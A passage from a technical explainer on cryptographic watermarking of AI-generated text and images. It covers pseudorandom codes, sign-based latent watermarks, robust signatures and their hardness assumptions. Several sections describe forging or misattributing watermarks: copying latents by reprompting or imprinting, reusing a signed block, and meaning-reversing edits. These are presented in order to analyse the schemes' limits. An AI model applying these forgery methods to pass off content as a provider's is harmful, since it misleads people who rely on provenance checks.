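3. To make a codeword, choose a random vector s and a sparse random noise vector e, and output Gs ⊕ e. The symbol ⊕ means adding bit by bit, so e flips a few bits of Gs.
4. To test a string x, count how many checks it fails. Flag it if the number is below (1/2 − r^(−1/4)) · r.

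A string unrelated to the key fails about half the checks, while a codeword fails fewer because Gs satisfies them all and the noise causes only some to fail.

### A worked example with four checks

This example uses eight-bit strings and four secret checks, each covering three positions. The table shows whether each check covers an even or odd number of 1s in a codeword, in the same codeword with its fifth bit flipped, and in an unrelated string.

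| Secret check | Codeword 10101001 | Fifth bit flipped: 10100001 | Unrelated string 01110010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1, 3, 6 | even | even | odd |
| Positions 2, 3, 8 | even | even | even |
| Positions 1, 5, 7 | even | odd | odd |
| Positions 4, 6, 7 | even | even | even |
| Checks satisfied | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Four checks are too few for a useful detector. A random string satisfies at least three of them with probability 5/16, so a detector that required only three would flag about 31% of unmarked content. With 10,000 checks, Christ and Gunn's detector flags a string that fails fewer than 40% of them. A random string fails 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the threshold is 20 standard deviations below the average.

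The number of positions per check determines how well the code withstands errors. If each bit is wrong with probability p, a check covering t positions comes out even with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

Cloudflare measured an average bit error of 18% when inverting Stable Diffusion images. At that error rate, about 63% of the checks come out even with t = 3, and the detector flags the string. With t = 7, 52% come out even, and the detector misses the string under the same threshold.

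Small checks are easier to find, however, because an attacker can try every set of t positions and test whether the bits there add up to an even number unusually often across many outputs. A string of 16,384 bits, the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1's initial latent, has about 7 × 10¹¹ sets of three positions, which a determined attacker can search, and about 6 × 10²⁵ sets of seven. Christ and Gunn let t grow with the logarithm of n, which is as fast as t can grow while the code still tolerates a fixed share of errors.

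The noise e is necessary even though it makes detection harder. Without it, every codeword would satisfy the linear equations exactly, and an attacker with enough codewords could work out the equations with linear algebra. With the noise, telling codewords from random strings is the learning parity with noise problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. The proof also requires G to look like a random matrix despite the sparse checks hidden in it.

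Under these assumptions, Christ and Gunn prove that their text watermark is undetectable and survives random flips of any fixed share of its bits, as long as that share is below one half. The watermark also survives random deletions if the text has few repeated words. The text must have enough entropy, so the guarantee does not cover short or predictable answers.

Publishing G does not break undetectability, because codewords look random even to someone who knows G. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) favours this public-key arrangement, in which anyone can embed the mark but only a regulator with the secret checks can detect it. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether text came from some AI system. But anyone with G can write a valid codeword into their own content, so the mark cannot show which provider made the content. A provider who wants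 to prevent false attribution has to keep G secret as well.

Alrabiah and colleagues show that any robust, undetectable text watermark must contain a pseudorandom code. Suppose a user asks the watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange" and reads the answer as bits. The bits look random because the watermark is undetectable, and the detector recognises them even after some errors because the watermark is robust. The model with this prompt is therefore an encoder for a pseudorandom code, so building such a watermark is at least as hard as building the code.

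### Setting the signs of the initial latent

Gunn, Zhao and Song applied the code to image generators in 2024. Each number in a diffusion model's initial latent comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its sign is independent of its magnitude. The provider can therefore draw the magnitudes at random as usual and use the codeword to set the signs, with 1 for plus and 0 for minus.

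If the codeword were truly random, the latent would follow exactly the usual distribution. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) states that a pseudorandom codeword makes the latent computationally indistinguishable from ordinary noise. An efficient test for watermarked images would contradict the code's pseudorandomness. Anyone with such a test could take a string of bits, attach random magnitudes, run the model and apply the test to the image, which would distinguish codewords from random strings.

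To detect the watermark, the provider inverts the image, reads off the signs and decodes them. Wang and colleagues tested this watermark, which they call PRC, at a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. The detector found it in 99.7% to 100% of unaltered images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, in 94% to 97% after JPEG compression at quality 70, and in 84% to 91% after a strong blur.

Gaussian Shading++ is a successor to a watermark that reused a fixed pattern of signs. It puts a pseudorandom codeword in the first half of the latent and uses the message in that codeword to encrypt the provider's mark in the second half, so both halves change with every image.

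Averaging images exposes Tree-Ring's rings but does not work against either scheme. In a PRC image, every sign is equally likely to be plus or minus and varies from one image to the next. If an attacker averages the signs at one position over 5,000 perfectly inverted images, the average will typically be about 0.014 from zero, the same as for unwatermarked images. Comparing token frequencies also fails against a text watermark built from a pseudorandom code, because every token follows every context about as often as it does without the watermark.

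This protection holds only if the code's parameters make it pseudorandom in practice, and Cloudflare had trouble finding such parameters for Stable Diffusion. It could make the code tolerate errors in 33% of the bits, but only with checks so sparse that the code was not strongly pseudorandom. With parameters that made the code plausibly pseudorandom, it tolerated at most 5%. Cloudflare's inversion method got 18% of the signs wrong on average, so such a code would fail even on many unaltered images. Another pseudorandom code, built from a keyed function and a secret reordering of the bits, tolerated 1%. Gunn, Zhao and Song used a slower but more accurate inversion method, and a larger latent would also help. A working PRC detector therefore does not show that the watermark is cryptographically undetectable.

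### Making a new codeword from old ones

An undetectable watermark may still be forgeable on new content, even if an attacker can learn nothing from the outputs. Undetectability covers every test that an attacker can run without the key, but the detector uses the key. An attacker may therefore be able to make something that the detector flags without knowing why.

The basic parity-check code gives an example. Adding two codewords bit by bit gives

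(Gs₁ ⊕ e₁) ⊕ (Gs₂ ⊕ e₂) = G(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ⊕ (e₁ ⊕ e₂),

which is another codeword with more noise. In the example with four checks, 10101001 and 01101110 both satisfy every check. Their sum, 11000111, also satisfies every check, although it differs from one of them in five positions and from the other in four. An attacker can perform this addition without knowing any of the checks. If the provider adds the same fixed string to every codeword, the attacker adds three codewords instead of two, and the fixed string survives in the sum.

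To use this on images, an attacker would have to invert several images, and the errors would accumulate. With 18% of the signs wrong in each of three images, about 37% would be wrong in the sum, which leaves very little signal, though a more accurate inversion would leave more. Copying a single latent is easier, so this attack may not matter much in practice.

Soundness doesn't cover the sum of two codewords either, because that sum depends on the key. Christ and Gunn's definition, like the one in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), covers only strings chosen before the provider generates the key.

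### Attackers who can query the detector

Christ and Gunn's robustness proof covers errors that do not depend on the key or on earlier codewords, but real attackers see earlier outputs, and some can query the detector. Alrabiah and colleagues repeat an example in which a robust watermarked model is modified to give an unwatermarked answer whenever the prompt contains the watermark. Someone who has never seen a watermarked text cannot exploit this change, but anyone else can paste one of the model's answers back in as the next prompt and receive unwatermarked text.

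Alrabiah and colleagues first prove that a slightly modified version of the parity-check code withstands errors chosen by an attacker who knows G but not the secret checks. As far as this attacker knows, the secret checks could be any of the sparse checks that fit G, and the number of these grows faster than any polynomial in n. The proof shows that after any error pattern that changes at most a fixed fraction of the bits, below one half, noticeably more than half of these possible checks are still satisfied. The provider's actual checks behave like a random sample of them, so the detector still flags the string.

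If the code has to carry a message of at least one bit, the share of changed bits it can tolerate falls from a limit of one half to one quarter. An attacker can take a codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1, which agree in about half their positions, and build a string that differs from each in only about a quarter. The string can't decode to both messages.

They then define an ideal pseudorandom code, which also covers attackers who can query the decoder. The definition compares the real code with an imaginary system that keeps a record of everything it has issued:

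- When the attacker asks for a codeword for a message m, the system returns a fresh random string c and records the pair (m, c).
- When the attacker submits a string x for decoding, the system looks for a recorded c that differs from x in at most δn positions, where n is the length of the string. If it finds one, it returns the message recorded with c.
- If every recorded string differs from x in more than δn positions, the system returns ⊥, the symbol for "no message".

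A code is ideal if no efficient attacker can tell the real encoder and decoder, with more than negligible advantage, from an imaginary system that always rejects strings far from every codeword the attacker has seen. If the attacker could find such a string that the real decoder accepts, submitting it would reveal that the system is real. An efficient attacker therefore has only a negligible chance of finding one, even after many requests for codewords and many answers from the decoder. Alrabiah and colleagues build ideal codes for any δ below 1/4, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

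Their construction needs a sharp cutoff at δ. An ordinary decoder also accepts some strings past the cutoff, and its answers on strings past the cutoff could reveal information about the key. The encoder therefore chooses a random seed ρ and applies a keyed pseudorandom function to ρ and the message m to compute an authentication tag and the randomness for encoding. The decoder recovers ρ, m and the tag from the codeword, checks the tag and rebuilds the original codeword exactly. It returns ⊥ if the rebuilt codeword differs from the submitted string in more than δn positions. An attacker cannot compute a valid tag for a new seed and message, so adding old codewords together no longer produces a string that the decoder accepts.

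### Copying a valid codeword

The guarantee for ideal codes applies to strings of bits, but a provider wants to know who made a picture or a text. The detector converts content into bits before decoding. For an image, it does this by inversion, and two unrelated images can have almost the same initial latent. If an attacker copies the latent of a genuine image into a new one, the detector recovers a string close to a codeword that the provider issued, and an ideal code's decoder must by definition accept it. The tag and the sharp cutoff don't prevent this, because the copied codeword contains a valid tag and lies within the cutoff.

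Wang and colleagues measured how often this works against PRC and Gaussian Shading++ without any added defence. The provider generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using captions from the MS-COCO photo collection and a set of Stable Diffusion prompts. The forger worked from one watermarked image at a time. For reprompting, which generates a new picture from the copied latent, the forger used prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate image requests. For imprinting, the forger altered real MS-COCO photographs. The forger's substitute model was either the provider's own or the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the share of forgeries that the detector accepted.

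| Watermark and source prompts | Reprompting, provider's model | Reprompting, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Imprinting, provider's model | Imprinting, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC, MS-COCO | 95.6% | 75.1% | 99% | 99% |
| PRC, Stable Diffusion prompts | 92.2% | 69.2% | 100% | 98% |
| Gaussian Shading++, MS-COCO | 96.9% | 86.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading++, Stable Diffusion prompts | 94.7% | 78.1% | 100% | 100% |

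Each reprompting figure comes from 1,000 forgeries and each imprinting figure from 100, so differences of one or two percentage points between the imprinting figures mean little. The detector ran at the same false-positive rate as before, which measures soundness and does not cover forgeries.

Using the wrong model hurts reprompting much more than imprinting. One likely reason is that imprinting corrects its errors step by step, whereas reprompting generates the picture only once. Keeping the provider's model secret would therefore make reprompting somewhat less effective but would hardly affect imprinting. When Wang and colleagues used a larger generator, SDXL, as both the provider's model and the forger's, the detector accepted nearly every forgery. As a defence, they propose tying the watermark to what the image shows.

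Text watermarks can have the same weakness, depending on how they turn tokens into bits. Christ and Gunn mention two ways. One assigns a random bit to each token in the vocabulary. An attacker who knows this assignment can take the bits of a genuine response and have an open model write something else, choosing at each position only from tokens with the required bit, which make up about half the vocabulary. The new text can differ from the original in almost every word and still give the detector exactly the same bits. The other way writes out each token's full binary code, so two texts with the same bits are the same text. This prevents the substitution, but the attacker can still reverse the meaning of a response by changing a few words.

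Watermarks built on Christ and Gunn's framework are unforgeable only in a narrow sense. With an ideal code and a secret encoding key, no efficient attacker can produce a string that decodes unless it is close to a codeword the provider has issued, but anyone can still put an issued codeword into other content. Cloudflare defines unforgeability more broadly, as making it impossible for anyone but the operator to produce watermarked content, and writes that the framework would provide it, along with robustness and undetectability, if properly instantiated. Alrabiah and colleagues claim stronger robustness, rather than unforgeability, for image watermarks that use their codes. Lin and colleagues count these codes among the constructions that do not provide unforgeability by themselves.

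Christ and Gunn prove unforgeability for a separate component of their text watermark. This component lets anyone identify which part of a text the model wrote, and no efficient attacker can make it attribute text to the model that the model did not output. Lin and colleagues explain that it relies on a digital signature embedded in the text and does not survive edits. The robust detector based on the pseudorandom code still works after editing but lacks the signature's protection against forgery.

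## Watermarks built on digital signatures

Few undetectable text watermarks have a proof of unforgeability, and those few work by hiding a digital signature in the text. The holder of a secret key signs a message by computing a short string from the message and the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the string against the message, but no efficient attacker can produce a valid string for a message the key holder never signed.

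### Signing one block and hiding the signature in the next

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) set out to build a watermark that anyone can check in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. If only the provider can run the detector, a patient who wonders whether a chatbot wrote the summary of her medical records has to send the summary to the provider, and a court deciding whether the provider's model wrote an offensive text has to rely on the provider's answer. Publishing an ordinary watermark key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone forge the watermark.

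Their scheme keeps the signing key secret and publishes everything else. It generates text as follows:

1. The model writes a block t of ℓ tokens as usual.
2. The provider hashes the block and signs the hash, which gives the signature σ = Sign(H₁(t)).
3. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to σ, and a second hash of the block masks the result: c = H₂(t) ⊕ Encode(σ).
4. For each bit of c, the model drafts the next ℓ tokens and the provider hashes the draft to a single bit. If the bit matches, the provider keeps the draft. Otherwise the model drafts again.

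Suppose the next bit of c is 1 and the text so far ends with "The ferry leaves at noon." If the draft "Passengers should arrive" hashes to 0, the provider discards it. If the next draft, "Travellers must be at the", hashes to 1, the provider keeps it. Each draft has about an even chance of matching the bit, so embedding a bit takes two attempts on average.

The mask makes the bits of c look random. The hash splits the possible continuations into two groups of nearly equal probability, so picking a group at random and sampling from it gives almost the usual distribution. The proof assumes that no block of ℓ tokens has a probability above 2^(−α), and the remaining difference from ordinary text shrinks exponentially as α grows. All the hashes use a random string r from the public key, and the watermark is undetectable only to people without that key.

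When the next words are almost certain, every draft may hash to the wrong bit. After a fixed number of attempts, the provider keeps the best draft and accepts a wrong bit, which the error-correcting code later repairs.

To detect the watermark, a reader tries each position in the text as the start of t, recomputes the hashes, removes the mask, decodes σ and checks it with the public key. Any text that passes contains a block with a valid signature, so forging the watermark on a block the provider never signed requires breaking the signature scheme.

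In their implementation, Fairoze and colleagues measured the block length ℓ in characters, because tokenizers don't always split the same text the same way. One signature took about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters and about 2,000 with blocks of 32. They also had to stop the model from ending its response before the signature was complete, so a short answer cannot contain this watermark.

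GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of 250 completions for each setting. Average scores ranged from 27 to 40 out of 100 across all methods, including ordinary generation, and varied too much to rank the methods. This is some evidence that the watermark does not harm quality, but undetectability is a much stronger requirement. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate about one bit of entropy per word. At that rate, 16 characters contain about three bits, far too few to make the proven bound small.

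### One edit, and sixteen copied characters

If an editor capitalises "ferry" in the signed 16-character block "The ferry leaves", H₁ gives an unrelated value, so the signature no longer matches. H₂ changes too, so removing the mask yields noise instead of a codeword.

Edits after the signed block do similar damage. The hash for each bit also covers all the earlier text that carries the signature, so a change there scrambles about half of the bits that follow. The implementation's error-correcting code could repair only two errors. Fairoze and colleagues therefore guarantee detection only if a copied passage contains an unbroken stretch twice as long as a signed block and its signature together, which is about 2,000 tokens in the most compact setting. Christ and Gunn's signature-based component is similarly fragile.

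The scheme also guarantees less against forgery than it seems to. Fairoze and colleagues write that a forgery must consist overwhelmingly of genuine watermarked text. Their theorem requires only that it share ℓ consecutive tokens with a genuine response, which in the implementation means 16 or 32 characters. An attacker can exploit the difference:

- Take a genuine response and use the public key to extract the signature.
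- Keep the signed block, "The ferry leaves".
- Have an open model continue with anything at all, and resample until the hashes give the bits of the same masked signature.

None of these steps needs the signing key, and the detector accepts the result. The signature proves only that the provider's model once wrote "The ferry leaves". Signing a longer block would force the attacker to copy more, but it would also make honest edits more likely to break the signature.

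### Signatures that survive small changes

Lin and colleagues keep the design of signing one block and hiding the signature in the next, but use a signature that still verifies after small changes to the signed block. They build it from a property-preserving hash, which Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019. An ordinary cryptographic hash gives unrelated digests for two texts that differ by one letter. A property-preserving hash h gives digests from which anyone can compute whether the texts are close:

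Eval(h(y), h(ζ)) = Φ(y, ζ).

Here Φ is the closeness test, and the answer must be correct even for texts that an attacker chose with full knowledge of h.

For their concrete scheme, Lin and colleagues use a close relative of this hash, which compares the digest of one text with the whole of the other. A seven-bit example shows the principle. Write the positions of the 1s in binary and add them bit by bit, without carrying. The block y = 1011001 has 1s at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so its digest is

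001 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 111 = 001.

An editor flips the fifth bit, which gives 1011101 with digest 100. Adding the two digests gives 101, which is five in binary, so the fifth bit has changed. The verifier, which has never seen y, recovers it by flipping that bit back.

If the editor flips the second and fifth bits, the digests add up to 111, so the verifier flips the seventh bit and gets the wrong string. To catch this, the digest also includes an ordinary hash of y, which the wrong string does not match. Practical versions use much longer codes that can locate many changes at once.

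The robust signature of a block y consists of the digest h(y) and an ordinary signature τ of that digest. To check a block ζ, the verifier tests that τ is valid for the digest and that ζ is close to the text the digest came from. An attacker must therefore either forge an ordinary signature on a new digest or reuse an old digest with a distant text that the hash wrongly accepts as close.

Such a digest is long. To locate up to a fraction δ of changed bits in a block of n bits, it needs at least about n · H(δ) bits, where

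H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

This comes to 8% of the block's length for δ = 1%, 29% for δ = 5% and 47% for δ = 10%. The best known efficient codes need more, and the whole digest has to fit into the next block.

### The main theorem

Lin and colleagues hide each signature in a block of n bits so that the block looks like ordinary output and the signature can still be recovered after small changes. For secret detection they use an ideal pseudorandom code, and for public detection they adapt the resampling method of Fairoze and colleagues. The first block of a response carries random bits, and each later block carries the robust signature of the block before it.

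The detector slides a window of 2n bits over the text, decodes a signature from the second half of the window and checks it against the first half. The theorem gives two guarantees, each of which holds except with negligible probability:

- **Robustness:** if a text contains 2n consecutive bits whose two halves are close to two consecutive blocks of a genuine response, the detector flags it.
- **Unforgeability:** if the detector flags a text, the text contains n consecutive bits that are close to a block of a genuine response.

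The unforgeability guarantee depends only on the signature, so it holds even if the attacker has the detection key, including in the version meant for secret detection. It also holds for any language model, however predictable its output, although the detector may miss genuine text if the output is too predictable.

Robustness covers 2n bits and unforgeability only n, because the last block in the window carries a signature but the detector checks no signature on that block itself. In the public version, the key for reading a hidden message also lets anyone write one. An attacker can therefore copy one signed block and write the next from scratch, as in the attack on the earlier scheme, except that the copied part must be a full block.

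Lin and colleagues reduce the attacker's share with a detector that requires r blocks in a row to verify. A flagged text must then contain r − 1 blocks that are close to consecutive blocks of a single response. These blocks make up half of the r-block window when r = 2 and nine tenths when r = 10. However, with r = 10 the detector misses anyone who copies fewer than ten blocks.

Lin and colleagues want the detector to catch a student who copies part of an essay, so it flags a text if any window in it verifies. A flag therefore does not show that the rest of the text came from the model. For example, a hateful pamphlet that quotes two blocks of a chatbot's recipe would be flagged.

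Their second property, recoverability, helps here because a recovery algorithm can use the detection key to return the original blocks from the altered text. It works as in the seven-bit example, where the verifier found the changed position and restored y. From a run of r approximately copied blocks, it returns the first r − 1 in their original wording. The algorithm provably finds the original whenever someone has copied enough of it, and returns nothing that the model did not write. A teacher could compare a student's essay with the recovered text, and a provider could show that its model wrote the recipe but not the pamphlet.

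Recovery does not require the model or the prompt, so anyone can do it when detection is public. This could expose a user who replaces a name in a response with a row of dots before publishing it, because readers with the public key can restore the name if the change is small enough.

### What the construction requires

The table compares the implemented scheme with the two versions that Lin and colleagues propose. In their versions, ℓ is the number of bits of text that carry one hidden bit in the public scheme, and n is the block length in bits.

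| | Fairoze and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, secret detection | Lin and colleagues, public detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes allowed in the signed block | None | A fixed share of the bits, below one quarter | A share of about 1/(ℓ log n) |
| What a flagged text must contain | ℓ tokens copied exactly | n bits close to a genuine block | n bits close to a genuine block |
| Entropy needed for detection | Some in nearly every block of ℓ tokens | A high share of all bits | Some in every ℓ bits |
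| Implementation | Yes | None reported | None reported |

Both robust versions tolerate only substitutions, but ordinary editing often adds and removes words too. Inserting a comma inside a block moves every later bit of the block to a new position, where it disagrees with the original about as often as a random bit would. Text inserted before a copied block does no harm, because the detector tries every starting position. Lin and colleagues believe that signatures tolerating insertions and deletions are feasible, but they do not build any.

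The secret version needs far more entropy than ordinary text has. The ideal pseudorandom code tolerates errors in less than a quarter of the bits, and embedding a codeword in text itself causes errors. Under Christ and Gunn's sampling rule, a text bit differs from its codeword bit with probability 1/2 − min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability of writing a 1. To keep the average error rate below one quarter, min(p, 1 − p) must average more than one quarter, which takes at least half a bit of entropy per binary digit. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens needs 16 digits per token, so each token would need at least eight bits of entropy. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that typical text has about one bit per word. The version would need a more efficient way of turning tokens into bits before it could work on ordinary prose.

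The public version needs less entropy but tolerates very few changes. If 16 characters (ℓ = 128 bits) carry each hidden bit and a block has about n = 65,000 bits, then 1/(ℓ log n) is about 1/2,048. Ignoring constant factors, the watermark tolerates one flipped bit in every 256 characters, and changing a single letter often flips several bits. The first 128 bits of the block that carries the signature must also stay unchanged.

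Lin and colleagues report no implementation, so the practical size of a block is unknown. The earlier scheme's implementation gives a rough lower estimate. Its 328-bit signature and a standard 256-bit hash total 584 bits, which fill 9,344 characters at one bit per 16 characters. Any data the provider adds for locating changes would make the block longer. Detection needs two such blocks, or about 3,000 words of English.

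### Public or secret detection

Public detection lets a patient or a court check a text without the provider's help, but it also helps attackers. Someone trying to remove the watermark can privately test each edit as often as necessary, whereas a provider that runs a private detector can limit or refuse queries. Anyone with the public key can also identify watermarked responses, so the watermark is no longer hidden from the people most likely to study it.

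*DHMark* (2026) relies partly on a registry for verification. As the model generates text, each candidate token gets a label that anyone can check, and watermarked text agrees with one authorised pattern of labels more often than expected by chance. A verifier needs the provider's public keys and the registry's records, but not the secret sampling key or a live service run by the provider. The scheme therefore depends on someone maintaining the registry and keeping it trustworthy.

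### Comparing the detector with a complete record

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, state the goal of watermarking differently. They imagine a ledger, a log of every prompt the model has received and every response it has given. A fixed rule decides from the ledger whether a string ζ belongs to the provider, and R(ζ) = 1 if it does. The rule can also accept strings that are close to a recorded one. A watermark is faithful if its detector almost always gives the same answer without the ledger:

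Pr[ Ver(ζ) ≠ R(ζ) ] ≤ negl(λ),

for every efficient attacker who can query both the model and the detector before choosing ζ. If the detector flags a string that the ledger rule rejects, it has made a false positive. The opposite error is a failure of robustness.

A provider could use the ledger itself, but Song and Shahabi point out that it would contain private conversations, that some services promise customers they keep no records, and that public checking would require a shared, constantly updated copy.

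This approach also raises a problem that the unforgeability game does not cover. A user can tell a model to copy a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page then appears in the ledger as a response. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a string chosen before the ledger begins almost never count as the provider's, even if an attacker tries to plant it. To meet this requirement, the rule must reject passages that the model was very likely to write given the prompt.

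Neither signature scheme has such a rule. A user could ask for a response that opens with a given passage and then continues freely. If the model complies, the provider signs the passage, and the continuation has enough entropy to carry the signature. This is not a forgery under Lin and colleagues' definition, because the model wrote the words. A provider could reduce the problem by signing only blocks that were improbable given the prompt, but this would leave more of its output unsigned.

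Song and Shahabi show that an ideal pseudorandom code is faithful for a model that chooses every bit by a fair coin toss. Real text follows the codeword only approximately, so a string can be close to a codeword but far from every response. Lin and colleagues therefore add a signature instead of relying on the code.

The definition of faithfulness covers attackers who can query the detector but do not have its key. For attackers who have the key, Song and Shahabi sketch broader forms of unforgeability that would be compatible with robustness. They do not construct a scheme and only conjecture that suitable cryptographic tools can be built. Two months later, in February 2026, they and Lin published the robust signatures, which are one such tool.

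### How much robustness is possible

Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that holds under any hardness assumptions. If a watermark encodes its signal in symbols from an alphabet of size q, no detector can stay both sound and reliable once an attacker can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, which is one half for bits.

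The limit holds for bits because an attacker can replace each one with a fair coin toss. This changes about half of the bits and leaves a random string with no trace of the codeword, so a detector that flags it would flag random content just as often. With four symbols, random replacement changes 75% of them on average, which again matches the limit. Francati and colleagues show that the limit holds even if the provider accepts a fixed rate of false positives on random content. They also give simple constructions that work at every lower rate of changes, so the limit is tight.

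Everyday edits can change a watermark too much for its decoder to recover. Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images carrying the watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song, which sets the signs of the initial latent from a pseudorandom code. The images looked intact, but about half of the signs flipped and the decoder consistently failed to recover the codeword. The result concerns removal, but it also matters for forgery, because a detector that tolerates nearly that many changes accepts strings that have little in common with anything the provider issued.

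Edits that preserve meaning are even harder to withstand. Fairoze and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and others that, in general, no watermark can survive every edit that preserves a text's quality and meaning. They aim for a weaker kind of robustness to which the proof does not apply.

In 2025, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and others examined whether an image watermark can be both robust and publicly detectable. According to Lin and colleagues, the design signs a compact numerical description of the image, computed for example by a neural network, and accepts any image with a similar description. Fairoze and colleagues then found that they could easily produce images that look different but have nearly the same description, so the signature guarantees little. Lin and colleagues reply that a property-preserving hash would rule out such collisions because it reflects the distance between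 the images themselves. However, the hashes available for this measure distance between pixel values and may be too slow to use.

### A one-word edit that reverses the meaning

These schemes also accept small edits that reverse the meaning of a genuine text. Changing "decrease" to "increase" in "Regular screening can decrease mortality" flips only six bits in standard character encoding. A block of 2,000 characters has 16,000 bits, so a signature that tolerates changes to 1% of them accepts up to 160 flipped bits. Even the public version's rough limit of one bit in 2,048 allows seven.

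The detector therefore flags the altered text, which the unforgeability guarantee does not cover. Lowering the tolerance doesn't help much. In the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, the edit would break the signature of the block it falls in, but a long response can contain several signed blocks, and the detector flags the text if even one signature is intact.

With a recoverable watermark, the provider can answer the accusation because the recovery algorithm returns the block with "decrease" in it, which anyone can compare with the altered version. This works only if people look at the recovered text, since a detector that outputs only yes or no would attribute the false claim to the provider. It also fails for the last block of a copied passage, because that block's signature is in the next block, which the attacker can leave out. If the attacker edits the last block and changes few enough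 bits for its hidden message to survive, the text is still flagged, but the recovery algorithm cannot restore the altered sentence.

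## The hardness assumptions and how they have held up

The proofs of undetectability and unforgeability all assume that some problem is too hard to solve. Each proof is a reduction, a procedure for converting any successful attacker into a solver for that problem.

The reduction for a pseudorandom code works the same way for text as for images. Anyone who could recognise watermarked output could also tell codewords from random strings, by running the model on a string of bits and checking whether the output is watermarked.

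A reduction applies to all sufficiently long keys but doesn't specify how long they must be. The solver it builds from an attacker may also be much weaker than the attacker. In Christ and Gunn's reduction for hiding r secret parity checks in a matrix, an attacker with advantage ε yields a solver with advantage only ε/r. The image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song has nearly 16,000 checks, so the solver's advantage could be nearly 16,000 times smaller than the attacker's. The theorem still holds, but a provider has to allow for this loss when choosing a key size.

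### Which problem each watermark depends on

| Watermark | Property proved | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| First undetectable watermarks (Christ, Gunn and Zamir) | Undetectability | Inverting some one-way function |
| Pseudorandom codes (Christ and Gunn) | Undetectability | Learning parity with noise in a stronger, subexponential form, or the ordinary form together with planted XOR |
| Ideal pseudorandom codes (Alrabiah and colleagues) | Undetectability, and rejection of strings far from every issued codeword | Learning parity with noise, for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time |
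| Robust signatures (Lin and colleagues) | Unforgeability | Forging an ordinary digital signature, and fooling a property-preserving hash |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Almost all of modern cryptography would fail if no such function existed, so this is the safest assumption in the table. Ordinary signatures also have a long record of protecting websites and software updates. Lin and colleagues' method works with any standard signature scheme, so a provider could replace one that turned out to be weak. Property-preserving hashes are newer, but the version for changed bits relies on little more than an ordinary hash for which nobody can find two texts with the same value.

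The secret-detection version of the watermark hides the signatures with an ideal pseudorandom code, so it also depends on learning parity with noise being hard. If that problem were easy, attackers could detect the watermark but still could not forge a signature.

### Learning parity with noise

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of solving linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. The example below has three unknown bits, s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, which are added modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The solver sees the equations and the published sums, one of which is wrong.

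| Position | Equation | Correct sum | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ + s₃ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | s₂ + s₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | s₁ + s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | s₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | s₁ | 1 | 1 |

Without errors, any three independent equations would give the answer. Here, equations 2, 5 and 6 give the correct bits 1, 0, 1, which disagree with the published sums only at position 4. Equations 4, 5 and 6 give 1, 1, 1, which disagree at positions 2 and 3. The solver can try all eight combinations of bits and keep the one with the fewest disagreements.

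This becomes infeasible as the number of unknowns g grows. A solver can pick g equations at random and hope that all are correct, which happens with probability (1 − η)^g if a fraction η of the sums is wrong. With 10% errors, this succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts for 200 unknowns and about once in 2¹⁵² attempts for 1,000 unknowns. Faster methods exist, but none is efficient.

In the notation used for pseudorandom codes, the equations are the rows of the matrix G, the unknowns are the vector s, and the published sums are Gs ⊕ e. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient algorithm given G can distinguish Gs ⊕ e from random bits.

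### Why the codes need more than ordinary LPN

LPN uses a random matrix, but the matrix in a pseudorandom code contains hidden parity checks. A check on t positions means that those t rows of G add up to zero. In the example, rows 1, 5 and 6 do so because s₁ and s₃ each appear twice. The published sums at those positions, 0, 1 and 1, therefore add up to zero whatever the unknowns are, unless errors interfere. Anyone who finds such a set of rows can use it to recognise codewords.

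Christ and Gunn give two arguments that an attacker cannot detect the hidden checks in G. One relies on G having very few columns. A random matrix with n rows and g columns contains about C(n, t)/2^g sets of t rows that sum to zero, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the n rows. If g is small enough, a random matrix has many such sets, so the planted ones do not stand out. Christ and Gunn prove that with checks on about log n positions and g = c(log n)² columns, for a suitable constant c, even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot tell G from a random matrix.

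However, s then has only g = c(log n)² unknown bits, so n = 2^√(g/c). An attacker whose running time is polynomial in n can therefore take 2^O(√g) steps to find them. The standard LPN assumption covers only attackers whose running time is polynomial in g, so the proof needs the stronger assumption that LPN resists attackers running for 2^O(√g) steps, which is called subexponential hardness. This assumption is plausible because the best known algorithms need far more steps, about 2^(g/log g).

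The other way is to give G many more columns, n^ε for some constant ε between 0 and 1. Ordinary LPN is then enough to hide s, but a random matrix of this shape would contain no small sets of rows that add up to zero. The proof therefore needs the planted XOR assumption, that nobody can detect the planted sets. Christ and Gunn acknowledge that this assumption is not standard.

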